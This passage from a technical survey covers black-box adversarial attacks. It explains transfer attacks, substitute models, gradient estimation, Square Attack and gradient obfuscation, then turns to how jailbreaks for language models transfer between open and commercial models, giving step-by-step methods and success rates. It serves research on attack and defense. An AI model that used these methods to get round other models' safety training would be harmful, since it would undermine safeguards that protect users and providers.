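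Finding the boundary is easy, though. Suppose a model labels one picture "dog" and another "cat", and the attacker blends them, with 0% being the dog picture and 100% the cat picture. Somewhere in between, the label changes. The attacker tries the 50% blend first. If the model labels it "cat", there must be a change between 0% and 50%, so the attacker tries 25% next. If the model labels that one "dog", the change is between 25% and 50%. Each one-bit answer halves the interval, so ten answers locate the boundary to one part in 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Another ten would narrow it to about one part in a million.

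This procedure, called bisection, needs a model that always gives the same answer to the same input. It finds only one point on the boundary, along one line through a space with 150,528 dimensions. To know which way to move from there, an attacker has to learn how the boundary slopes, and answer-only attacks use most of their queries to do this.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, tried to turn this kind of reasoning into a general law for language models. They claim that if each reply carries I bits about whether the attack succeeds, an attacker who accepts a failure rate of ε needs at least log₂(1/ε)/I queries. This minimum can't be right for a yes-or-no target. A reply that revealed the answer would carry one bit, and one query would be enough, but the formula gives a minimum of ten for a failure rate of 0.1%.

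Their measurements are more useful than the theorem. They ran three kinds of attack, including jailbreaks, on seven models, and varied what the attacker could see. Attacks took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the answer's text, about a hundred when the attacker also saw logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities), and a few dozen when the model's full reasoning was visible. One of the attack methods, GCG, normally also uses gradients, so these counts don't isolate how much the information in the replies helps. Still, they suggest that attacks need noticeably more queries when an API withholds log probabilities and reasoning, as several commercial APIs now do.

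### The bad inputs are still there

These numbers all describe how much work it takes to find an adversarial input, and none of them affects whether one exists. Adding "meeting" gets the spam message past the toy filter whether or not the filter's owner hides the weights. A spammer who can read the weights picks that word immediately. A spammer who can't might have to find it by trying dictionary words one at a time until a message arrives, which takes at most 10,000 messages if the dictionary has 10,000 words.

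Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, treat black-box and white-box access as two ends of a scale measured by the number of queries. As that number grows without limit, the attacker learns the model's behavior completely. Głuch and Urbanke define a training method's query complexity as the number of queries an attacker needs to cause half as many errors as a white-box attacker could. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task and the training method, but not the training examples.

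Głuch and Urbanke point out that for some tasks nobody can train a model that resists an attacker with unlimited resources, but it may still be possible to train one that resists an attacker with a limited number of queries. They proved that a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each new point the label of the closest training example, can have this kind of resistance. On an artificial two-dimensional task, the attacker needs a number of queries proportional to the number of training examples, because each stretch of the boundary depends on a few nearby examples and reveals little about the rest. They suspect that neural networks may be far less secure against query-limited attackers. Their guarantees cover only simple artificial tasks, so they can't be used to set a safe query limit for a commercial model.

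### Defenses that broke the gradient

Researchers have sometimes assumed that a model has no bad inputs because their search failed to find any. Nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, claimed without mathematical proof that their defenses for image classifiers would hold against white-box attackers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined all nine and found that seven worked mainly by making the gradient useless. Its attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other one partially.

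They called this effect obfuscated gradients and found three versions of it.

In the first, the gradient is missing or wrong. One defense replaced each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. As the brightness rises, the row changes only in steps, so the gradient between steps is zero. The defense's designers reported 50% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 0% by keeping the steps when running the network forward but treating them as a smooth ramp when calculating the gradient.

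In the second version, the gradient is random. Another defense randomly switched off some of the network's units on every run, so the gradient from one run did not reliably apply to the next. Averaging the gradients from ten runs at each step gave a usable direction, and accuracy again fell to 0%.

The third version involves long computations, such as a clean-up program that repeatedly adjusts the picture before the classifier sees it. Multiplying the rates of change through so many steps gives numbers that are far too large or too small. For one such defense, the designers had reported 46% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues replaced the clean-up step with a simpler approximation when working backward through the computation, and reduced accuracy to 9%.

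The attacks did not reduce the claimed robustness of the two remaining defenses. Both trained the classifier on adversarial examples, and one was the method of Mądry and colleagues. This training changes which inputs fool the model, whereas the other seven defenses mostly made those inputs harder to find. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) states that changes to the input that fool the model still exist when a defense obfuscates its gradients.

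One warning sign is that attacks without the gradient do better than attacks with it. This shouldn't happen, since a white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can. When the designers of the staircase defense combined it with adversarial training, their own white-box attack left accuracy at 80%, while adversarial examples made on a different model cut it to 67%. Athalye and colleagues listed five such signs and warned that they might not catch every case. Others began to treat the list as a complete test. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) pointed out that a defense can pass it and still owe its apparent strength to obfuscation.

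An API resembles these defenses in some ways. Returning a sampled token instead of a probability makes the output random and makes it change in steps, and hiding the weights removes any remaining gradient. As with the seven defenses, the failure of gradient descent is no evidence that the model would resist a different attack.

But the attackers of 2018 needed the weights for every one of their repairs. They could replace one layer's unusable gradient because they could compute the gradients of all the other layers. Even when they approximated a layer with a smooth stand-in, they needed the real network for the forward pass. Using the stand-in in both directions made the attack much weaker or made it fail entirely. An API customer can't compute gradients through the model's layers, so the six complete breaks out of seven are little evidence of how often an attack through an API would succeed.

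An API also makes the number of steps in an attack matter more. Athalye and colleagues argued that a defense isn't more robust just because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one, which is plainly right when the attacker has a private copy of the model. They used up to 10,000 steps of gradient descent, and nobody could have stopped them. Against an API, every step is a query that the operator can charge for, log or refuse. A defense that forces an attacker to make ten times as many queries could therefore provide real protection if the operator notices them.

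### Did APIs block gradient attacks?

An API blocks gradient attacks in the sense that an attacker can't run projected gradient descent or GCG on the target's own weights. Without the weights and intermediate values, the attacker can't compute the gradient directly, and estimating it one input at a time takes about 75,000 times as much work.

Hiding a model's weights behind an API does not make it safe from adversarial examples, or even from attacks that use gradients. An attacker can compute gradients on a surrogate model, estimate the target's gradients from the scores the API returns, or search for adversarial examples using only the model's answers.

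An attacker can still get a useful signal from the most restrictive common interface, which returns text with no numbers. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, found that models are bad at stating how confident they are but fairly good at judging which of two inputs is closer to a given result. Each judgment gives the attacker one bit, much like the comparisons that Jamieson and colleagues had studied. Using only these judgments, and no surrogate, the researchers altered photographs so that GPT-5 mini no longer recognized the main object in 35% of 57 cases, and Claude Opus 4 in 26%. The average number of queries per search ranged from 5 to 450 across the paper's attacks on images and text. A single finite-difference gradient for one of the photographs, which had 150,528 input values each, would have taken 150,529 queries.

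## Can an attack computed on one model work on another?

An attacker who can't compute gradients on a hosted model can compute them on a different model, use them to build an adversarial input, and send that input to the hosted model. This is called a transfer attack, and the model that supplies the gradients is called the surrogate. The attacker may need only one query to the target, to deliver the finished input. Success depends on how much the two models have in common, which the attacker can't check directly because the target's internals are hidden.

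### Transfer between small networks

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), the paper that gave adversarial examples their name, also reported that they transfer between models. The researchers trained several networks to read handwritten digits, computed adversarial examples for one and tested them on the others. In the hardest version of the test, they split 60,000 digits into two halves and trained networks on each half separately, so that networks from different halves had no training images in common.

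The examples fooled the network they were made for every time. They fooled a network with a different layout, trained on the same half of the training data, 26.2% of the time, and a network trained on the other half 5.9% of the time. That last rate is not far above the 2.4% that the same network got wrong with random noise of the same size.

But these were the smallest changes that fooled the first network. The researchers then enlarged them, so that a typical pixel changed by 10% of the range from black to white instead of 6%. The error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while random noise of the same size still produced an error rate under 3%. A likely explanation is that the smallest change puts a picture only just across the first network's decision boundary, and the other network's boundary lies in a similar direction but slightly farther away. This is why transfer attacks usually make larger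 changes than white-box attacks.

### Training a substitute on the target's answers

Szegedy and colleagues trained all the networks themselves, on data they had chosen. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that an attacker needs to know far less. They uploaded a standard set of digit images to commercial services run by MetaMind, Amazon and Google, and each service trained and hosted a classifier whose weights they never saw. They then attacked each classifier as if they knew nothing about it or its training data, using only the label it gave to each picture.

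The attack trains a substitute, which is a surrogate built from the target's own answers:

1. Collect a few pictures of the right kind. In one version the researchers drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad.
2. Send them to the target and record its labels.
3. Train a network on the pictures and labels.
4. Make a new picture from each old one by taking a small step that changes the substitute's output quickly.
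5. Get the target's labels for the new pictures, retrain on the larger set and repeat.

The new picture in step 4 is

x_new = x + λ × sign(gradient of the substitute's score for the target's label)

with λ = 0.1. This is nearly the fast gradient sign method, but here it chooses training data. The target's labels are most informative where the output is changing, because that is where the decision boundary is likely to be. When the researchers made new pictures with random noise instead, the substitute failed to learn. Each round doubles the set, so after six rounds 100 pictures have become 6,400.

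The substitute that started from the trackpad digits classified only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly. The MetaMind model, which had about 95% accuracy, still misclassified 78.7% of the adversarial examples computed on that substitute. When the researchers started from 150 digits from the standard test set instead, the substitute reached 81.2% accuracy and the MetaMind model misclassified 84.2% of its adversarial examples. The attack made large changes to the pixels, up to 0.3 of the range from black to white, but people could still read the digits.

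For Amazon and Google, the researchers tried two kinds of substitute, a neural network and a logistic regression, which turns weighted sums of the pixels directly into probabilities. These are the shares of adversarial examples that each target misclassified:

| Queries | Amazon, neural substitute | Amazon, logistic substitute | Google, neural substitute | Google, logistic substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
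| 800 | 87.4% | 96.2% | 84.5% | 88.9% |
| 2,000 | 95.7% | 95.8% | 91.6% | 97.7% |
| 6,400 | 96.8% | 96.4% | 97.2% | 92.1% |

In the 2,000-query version, the researchers made new pictures from only 400 randomly chosen ones in each of the last three rounds, and periodically reversed the direction of the step. Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was a logistic regression, which probably explains why a logistic regression substitute did so well after only 800 queries. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) also attacked Amazon's and Google's services, relying on transfer both between models of the same kind and between different kinds.

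Estimating gradients by finite differences would use queries much less efficiently. A digit picture has 784 pixels, so estimating the gradient for one picture takes 785 queries, and the API has to return scores. With about the same number of queries, and only labels in return, Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute that they could use to compute attacks for all 10,000 test digits without querying the target again.

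Reading digits is an easy task to copy, however. Papernot and colleagues also tried a harder one, recognizing 43 kinds of traffic sign, against a target they trained on their own machine. They started from 500 or 1,000 pictures, and the target misclassified 64% to 69% of the adversarial examples. They also concluded that the substitute's design has a limited effect on transfer, which seems too strong, because transfer rates in their digit tests ranged from 43% to 76% across nine designs, and the best was an exact copy of the target's design. The substitute's accuracy mattered less. In the traffic sign test, examples from a substitute with 60% accuracy transferred about as well as those from two with 71%.

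A substitute also gets around defenses that only spoil the target's gradients. The researchers trained one digit model to resist small changes and then attacked it with larger ones. Examples computed with the model's own gradients fooled it 10% of the time, and examples from a substitute fooled it 39% of the time. Athalye and colleagues later listed this pattern, in which an attack works better without the target's gradients than with them, as a warning sign of such defenses. When the researchers trained the model on changes as large as those in the attack, the substitute's success rate fell to 1.3%. So a defense can stop transfer if it changes which inputs fool the model.

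### Attacking several surrogates at once

These results are all for untargeted attacks, which succeed if the target gives any wrong label. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) also tested targeted attacks, which aim for a particular label. It used five well-known image classifiers with 1,000 possible labels, and 100 full-size photographs that all five classified correctly. Each network misclassified between 61% and 95% of the untargeted examples computed on another network. Targeted examples computed on one network made another give the chosen label at most 4% of the time, and larger changes to the photographs didn't help.

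To see why, the researchers altered a photograph of an anemone fish along two directions, the gradient of one network and a random direction, and mapped the labels that each network gave to the altered versions. The region in which the networks still recognized the fish had almost the same outline for all five. Farther out, the networks gave different labels, and no network used more than 21 of the 1,000 labels anywhere on the map. An untargeted attack only has to move the image out of the region where the networks agree, but a targeted attack has to move it to a place where two networks give the same wrong label, and along most directions there is no such place.

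Liu and colleagues got further by attacking several surrogates together. If pᵢ is the probability that surrogate i gives to the wanted label, the loss for four surrogates is

loss = −log[(p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄) / 4]

A change that exploits a quirk of one network raises only one of the four probabilities. To get the loss close to zero, the attacker must find a change that works on all four networks, and such a change is more likely to also work on a fifth.

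Each of the five networks served in turn as the target for attacks computed on the other four. Targeted attacks produced the wanted label for 11% to 46% of the pictures, and untargeted attacks succeeded at least 94% of the time. Three of the five networks were ResNets with different numbers of layers. When the target was a ResNet, two of the four networks used to compute the attack were also ResNets, and targeted attacks succeeded 38% to 46% of the time. The rate was 24% for VGG-16 and 11% for GoogLeNet, whose designs differed from all the others. An attacker who knows nothing about the target should probably expect a rate nearer these lower figures. The targeted attacks also changed the pictures a lot, by about 30 of the 256 brightness levels for a typical pixel.

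The same pictures worked to some extent on Clarifai, a commercial image-labeling service with an unknown model, unknown training data and its own list of labels. The researchers made the pictures without querying it. Of 100 targeted pictures made with four surrogates, 76% got labels that had nothing to do with the original, and 18% got labels close to the one the researchers wanted. For pictures made with one surrogate, the figures were 57% and 2%. In one successful case, they altered a photograph of a pug so that the surrogates labeled it a sea lion, and Clarifai's labels included "sea seal" and "ocean". The researchers judged these matches by eye.

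### Why would two models fail on the same input?

Liu and colleagues also found that the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles to one another. If they were exactly at right angles, a small change along one network's gradient would have almost no effect on the other's loss. But the networks have so many inputs that even a slight overlap between their gradients can be enough for an attack to transfer.

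In the earlier linear example, a model with 150,528 inputs changes its score by 11.8 if every input moves by 2/255 in the right direction. Suppose the surrogate's signs match the target's on 52.5% of the inputs, which puts the two sets of signs about 87 degrees apart. The correct signs outnumber the wrong ones by 5% of the inputs, so the score moves by 5% of 11.8, or 0.59. That is small, but about 19 times the shift random signs would produce. If each input can move by 23/255, about the size of the changes Liu and colleagues used with single surrogates, the score moves by 6.8, which can take a label's probability from 3% to 97%.

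That leaves the question of where even a small overlap comes from. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that it comes from the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y × f(x) > 0

which means that it tends to point toward the right label. It is robust if this average stays positive after an attacker has altered every input, within the allowed limit, to make y × f(x) as low as possible. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. In the toy spam filter, the word "meeting" would be one. Legitimate mail really does contain it more often, so a filter that uses it is more accurate, but a spammer can add it to any message.

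Ilyas and colleagues think that image classifiers rely on many features like this, which are faint patterns that people don't notice. Networks trained on similar data would tend to learn the same patterns, so a change that exploits them would fool all those networks.

They tested this by building a training set that looks mislabeled. Each class was assigned a wrong label. If the wrong label for dogs was "cat", for example, they altered each photograph of a dog slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labeled it "cat". They trained a new network on the altered pictures and tested it on normal ones. If the new network had learned from what people can see, it would have called ordinary dogs cats and gotten almost everything wrong. Instead, it was right 43.7% of the time on a set with ten classes, where guessing would give 10%, and 64.4% of the time on a set of larger photographs.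 The slight alterations must therefore have contained patterns that really distinguish cats from other things.

The evidence linking this theory to transfer comes from a smaller experiment, in which the researchers trained five network designs on the mislabeled set. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original network. The theory predicts this, but it is a correlation across five designs. Ilyas and colleagues also cite an experiment by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer and found that a network can't learn to classify normal pictures from them. That result fits the theory's account of transfer, but it also shows that some adversarial examples have another cause. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features are less strange than they seem because they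 depend on the same underlying patterns as robust ones, and uses this idea to make targeted examples that transfer well.

If the theory is right, keeping the weights secret does little against this kind of attack, since the weakness comes from data that other people can collect too.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for something similar in language models. They took 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion weights. They sent each model 10,329 prompts, made by applying 33 known jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, and collected ten replies to each. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. They measured a jailbreak's strength on a model by its average score over the ten replies, and counted it as successful if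 the highest score was above 0.5.

To measure how similar two models are, the researchers gave both of them 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the internal values that each model computed for the end of each prompt. For every prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts with the closest internal values in each model. If the two lists share 50 prompts, they contain 150 different prompts in total, and the similarity is 50/150, or a third. The measure works for models of different sizes because it compares only these lists.

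The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Prediction was also good for some dissimilar pairs, but it was never poor for very similar ones. The pattern was clearer among models with at least 14 billion weights.

This is weaker evidence for shared flaws than it may seem. Some of the 33 methods are probably better than others on every model, so a method's strength on one model would predict its success on another even if the models' flaws were unrelated. Similar models often come from the same developer and may have had similar safety training. The researchers also took the internal values from a point 80% of the way through each model because that choice predicted transfer best, which inflates the correlation.

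The second experiment is more convincing because the researchers directly changed how similar the models were. They had one model answer 52,000 harmless instructions, then trained a model from a different family to imitate the answers, a method called distillation. The training data also included some of the second model's own refusals, to preserve its refusal behavior, but none of the first model's replies to harmful requests. In three such pairs, the imitator's internal values became more like those of the first model. Jailbreaks that worked on the imitator also transferred better to the first model, including both the fixed set and new ones optimized using the imitator's weights.

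### Optimized strings on language models

The best-known claim of transfer between language models comes from Zou and colleagues' 2023 paper on GCG, the attack that improves a gibberish suffix one token at a time. They optimized suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open chatbots, and tried several of them on each of 388 harmful requests. At least one suffix worked for 86.6% of the requests on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. The researchers suggested that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. If so, Vicuna was already an imitator of the kind that Angell and colleagues later built deliberately.

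Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested such suffixes among 13 open models and found, by contrast, that they transferred poorly and inconsistently. Much depended on how developers had made the models safe. Models trained only to imitate good answers were easy to attack, while those trained on comparisons between better and worse answers were very hard to jailbreak, even with suffixes optimized directly on them. Some suffixes may therefore have failed to transfer more because the target model was hard to attack than because it differed from the model they were computed on. Angell and colleagues likewise describe transfer as inconsistent, especially to models with heavy safety training.

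GCG is also limited as a transfer attack because surrogates attacked together normally need to share a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. GCG adds up the surrogates' gradients at each token position, and different tokenizers divide the same text differently. This restricts an attacker to related models. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) presents RAILS, which avoids the problem by not using gradients. RAILS replaces tokens at random, runs the resulting text through every surrogate using that surrogate's own tokenizer, measures the loss and keeps the best version. The combined loss gives more weight to surrogates that the string doesn't yet work on.

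In a direct attack on Llama 2, the basic version of RAILS, which does not use gradients, succeeded 42% of the time, and GCG, which uses them, succeeded 45% of the time. Both had the same amount of computation and one attempt per request, and the difference is within the margin of error. Someone who has a surrogate's weights may therefore gain little from its gradients, at least with suffixes of this length.

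The researchers then sent up to 20 strings per request to three commercial models. These are the shares of requests for which at least one string worked:

| Surrogates | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 68.3% | 14.6% | 31.7% |
| Llama 3 | 51.2% | 14.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen | 82.9% | 12.2% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3, Vicuna and Qwen | 61.0% | 22.0% | 41.5% |

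For comparison, the paper reports success rates for transferred GCG suffixes of 53.5% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 19.5% on GPT-4 Turbo and 12.5% on Gemini. The first two rates are well below the 2023 figures, but the model versions and the tests are different, so the gap doesn't measure how much the models improved.

Nurlanov and colleagues conclude that more varied surrogates consistently improve transfer. Their results support this for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini but not for GPT-4 Turbo, where adding Vicuna and Qwen to Llama 2 lowered the success rate from 14.6% to 12.2%. The percentages fit a test with 41 requests, which would make that drop one request and the rise to 22.0% with Llama 3 four requests. No one set of surrogates was best for all three targets, so an attacker who wanted the highest rate on each would have to know which set to use.

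Strings of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on the surrogate, but strings of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, since a long string can exploit more details specific to the surrogate. Using several surrogates, as Liu and colleagues did for images, guards against the same problem.

All three targets are old (the GPT models date from November 2023), and the researchers tested the models without the separate filters a provider may add. The results are good evidence that optimized strings can transfer, but weak evidence of how often they would work on a model released in 2026.

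### Pictures shown to language models

Many current language models accept pictures, which make attacks easier because they can be changed by tiny amounts. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) used gradients to make pictures meant to jailbreak a model whatever harmful request came with them. They tested more than 40 open models. The pictures worked on the models they were made for, even when made for several at once, but had little or no effect on other models, including those that shared the same image-processing part or language model. The attack partly transferred between saved versions of one model from different stages of its training, and between models that started out identical and were then trained on slightly different data. Using more surrogates helped if all of them were very similar to the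 target.

Yet pictures altered to keep a model from recognizing an object transfer to commercial models. Besides the query-based attack described earlier, Zhang and colleagues tested adversarial pictures computed on surrogate models. GPT-5 mini failed to recognize the main object in 71.9% of 57 pictures, and GPT-4o mini in 92.9%. The rates for three Claude models were lower, from 31.6% for Opus 4 to 49.1% for Sonnet 3.7. The transfer attack succeeded twice as often as the query-based attack on GPT-5 mini, but the two had similar success rates on Opus 4.

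The two papers' results are consistent if a jailbreak is treated as a targeted attack. An attack that hides a dog only has to stop the model from detecting it, and nearly any damage to the relevant features will do that. A picture that makes a model give a harmful answer has to push it toward one kind of output among very many. Liu and colleagues found the same gap between untargeted and targeted attacks on image classifiers in 2016. This is only a plausible reading, since neither of the two papers tested both kinds of attack on the same models.

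### Readable prompts

A jailbreak written in ordinary sentences may transfer because it works through its meaning, which any capable model will interpret in much the same way. A gibberish suffix depends instead on the surrogate's particular weights, which another model may not share. The readable prompt succeeds on any model that developers have failed to train to refuse that kind of approach.

In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find readable prompts that worked on one of four open-weight models, and then sent them unchanged to the other three. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 meant a nearly complete harmful answer. The table shows how many of the prompts reached at least 4:

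| Found on | Sent to Qwen3-8B | Sent to gpt-oss-20B | Sent to Llama 3.1 70B | Sent to gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | – | 16% | 64% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | – | 70% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 8% | – | 6% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 70% | 72% | 46% | – |

Prompts found on gpt-oss-120B, the hardest of the four models to jailbreak, worked fairly well on the others, but prompts found on the others seldom worked on it. Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to about a third of plain requests with no jailbreak, so high success rates against it partly reflect weak refusals rather than flaws it shares with other models. Attacks also seem to transfer better between related models. Prompts found on the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models worked on the smaller one 72% of the time, compared with 8% for prompts found on Llama.

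The researchers then sent 40 prompts found on gpt-oss-120B to five commercial models. GPT-4o mini gave a nearly complete harmful answer or worse to 90% of them, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash to 70% each. Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 17.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 15%. Fully harmful answers, which scored 5, were much rarer, ranging from 5% to 27.5% depending on the model.

All 40 prompts had received the highest score on gpt-oss-120B, so 70% is the success rate of prompts already known to work on another model. An attacker's success rate across all requests would be lower. The judge was also gpt-oss-120B, so any oddity in its judgment affected both the choice of prompts and the final scores.

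Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues attribute the difference in results between Claude and the other models to safety training. They may be right, but an outsider can't easily tell whether the model refused a prompt or a separate safety classifier blocked it. Shared ancestry doesn't explain the results well, because Google's Gemini 3 Flash was as vulnerable as OpenAI's GPT-5 to prompts found on an OpenAI model. A shared weakness in safety training would explain them better. If readable prompts exploit such a weakness, a developer can fix it without making the model any less similar to its competitors.

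Optimized strings can share features with prompts that people write. RAILS starts from random tokens, but Nurlanov and colleagues found that many of the strings it produced contained recognizable pieces of tricks people use, such as giving the model a role to play. Those pieces may be part of what transfers to other models.

### Do better surrogates help?

Attackers can now use more capable surrogates than Vicuna, such as gpt-oss-120B, but a more capable surrogate doesn't necessarily predict the target's mistakes better.

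The evidence is mixed on what makes a good surrogate, the model on which an attack is computed. Attacks computed on Papernot and colleagues' poorly trained substitutes transferred well, even though the substitutes misread many ordinary digits. In the RAILS experiments, Llama 3 was a newer and more capable surrogate than Llama 2, but strings optimized on Llama 3 alone did no better on GPT-4 Turbo and worse on the other two targets. For readable prompts, gpt-oss-120B was the most useful source, which may be because it was the hardest to jailbreak, since a prompt that gets past strong refusals is more likely to get past weaker ones.

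Similarity to the target has helped attacks transfer more consistently. It helped when Liu and colleagues attacked one ResNet with others, when Schaeffer and colleagues used near-copies of the target, and when Angell and colleagues trained imitators. An attacker can increase similarity through distillation, which trains a model on outputs that the target's API supplies. Papernot and colleagues did this for a digit classifier with a few hundred to a few thousand labels. Angell and colleagues trained each imitator on 52,000 replies, and the largest model they imitated had 27 billion weights and was openly available, so the method may not work as well on a leading commercial model. If it does, training the target to refuse harmful requests will not prevent the imitation, because the attacker can train the imitator using only harmless requests.

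## What can an attacker do with the numbers an API returns?

An attacker can compute exact gradients on a surrogate, but they are the gradients of a different model. If the target's API returns probabilities or other scores, the attacker can estimate the target's own gradient by changing an input slightly and measuring how the score changes. Doing this one input value at a time takes 150,529 queries per gradient for a 224 × 224 color picture, so practical attacks change many values at once.

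### Estimating a gradient from random directions

Suppose a score depends on two inputs and its gradient is (2, 1), which the attacker doesn't know. The attacker raises both inputs by the same small amount and finds that the score rises three times as much. Multiplying the direction, (1, 1), by this rate gives (3, 3). The attacker then raises the first input and lowers the second by the same amount, and the score rises at a rate of 1, which gives (1, −1). The average of (3, 3) and (1, −1) is (2, 1), the true gradient. The first measurement alone would have been useful, because (3, 3) points only 18 degrees away from (2, 1).

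Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, did the same for pictures, using random directions:

gradient at x ≈ average over directions u of [f(x + σu) − f(x − σu)] / 2σ × u

Here f is the probability of the label the attacker wants, u is a list of random numbers with one entry per input value, and σ is a small step. Each u takes two queries. The attacker then runs projected gradient descent with the estimate in place of the real gradient.

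An estimate made from far fewer directions than there are input values misses most of the gradient. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the gradient measures the estimate's quality. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose there are d input values and d random directions, all at right angles to one another. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared cosines between the gradient and these directions add up to 1, so each is 1/d on average. The squared cosine for an estimate made from k of the directions is the sum of k of these values, so we expect it to be k/d. For 1,000 directions and 150,528 input values, that is 1,000/150,528, or 0.0066. The cosine is therefore about 0.08, and the angle about 85 degrees.

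A small step along this estimate moves the score about 8% as far as an equally long step along the true gradient. In the earlier linear example, where every weight has size 0.01, an attacker who knows every sign moves the score by 11.8, and one who guesses the signs moves it by about 0.03. The estimate from 1,000 directions gets about 53% of the signs right and moves the score by about 0.8. An estimate from 9,000 directions gets about 60% right and moves the score by 2.4, which can be enough to change the label. That estimate takes 18,000 queries, about an eighth as many as the full gradient would take.

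Ilyas and colleagues tested the method on Inception v3, an image classifier with 1,000 labels and 268,203 input values. They chose a wrong label at random for each of 1,000 photographs and allowed each input value to change by up to 5% of the brightness range. The attack produced the chosen label for 99.2% of the photographs, with a median of 11,550 queries. Measuring a single gradient one input value at a time, with two queries per value, would have taken 536,406 queries.

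They estimated each gradient from only 50 queries, or 25 directions, which by the rule above gives a cosine of about 0.01 with the true gradient. Each step was barely better than a random guess, but a typical attack took about 230 steps, or 11,550 queries. One commercial image filter charged $2.40 per thousand queries at the time, so that many would have cost about $28.

Many APIs return scores for only the few most likely labels, so at first the attacker can't see the score for the label they want. To get a classifier to label a photograph of skiers as "dog" despite this, Ilyas and colleagues started with a photograph of a dog and changed it in small steps toward the photograph of skiers, using estimated gradients to keep "dog" among the labels returned. When the classifier returned only its top label and that label's probability, this method worked for 93.6% of the photographs, with a median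 of 49,624 queries.

The dog and the skiers come from their attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service. They didn't know its full list of labels, and its scores weren't probabilities. The finished picture still looked like the skiers, but the service gave "dog" its highest score, 91%. It also returned "snow", "arctic" and "winter", so it still recognized the scene. The changes were as large as a tenth of the brightness range. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that this picture took about 170 gradient estimates and 20,000 queries. One success proves that such an attack was possible on a commercial service, but it is little evidence of how often one would succeed.

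### Searching without a gradient

An attacker can also try random changes and keep the ones that help, without estimating a gradient at all. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, do this as follows:

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers the color values by the maximum allowed.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each of the three colors, raise every pixel in it by the maximum or lower every pixel by the maximum.
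3. Send the picture. Keep the square if the right label's lead over the best wrong label has shrunk, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat, using smaller squares as the search goes on.

The researchers tested untargeted attacks on 1,000 photographs, with up to 10,000 queries each and the same 5% limit on changes. The last column gives results for Bandits, an earlier method that estimates gradients. The query counts cover successful attacks only.

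| Target | Failures | Median queries | Average queries | Average for Bandits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.3% | 24 | 197 | 957 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 11 | 73 | 727 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 1 | 31 | 394 |

A median of 1 means that the stripes alone fooled VGG-16 on at least half of the photographs. Ilyas and colleagues needed 11,550 queries on the same Inception network, compared with 24 here, largely because they had to make the network produce one particular label out of 1,000.

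Square Attack needs few queries because it exploits how image classifiers work. Their early layers apply small square filters across the picture, and a patch of uniform change affects those filters more than scattered changes do. When the researchers instead changed the same number of pixels at random places and chose the sign of each change separately, the average number of queries on ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 401. The lower bounds on queries do not account for this kind of prior knowledge about classifiers.

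Square Attack's search can also do better than attacks that use the weights. Projected gradient descent works poorly on the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues when the limit applies to the overall size of the change instead of to each pixel. At one such limit, 100 restarts of projected gradient descent reduced the classifier's accuracy to 36.0%, while a single run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%. Better results from an attack that doesn't use the weights are one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed.

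### Log probabilities as a guide to jailbreaks

Square Attack uses the scores only to decide which of two pictures is closer to fooling the model. The same kind of search works for text, even though text can't be changed in small steps, provided the API returns a number that improves before the reply itself changes, such as a log probability.

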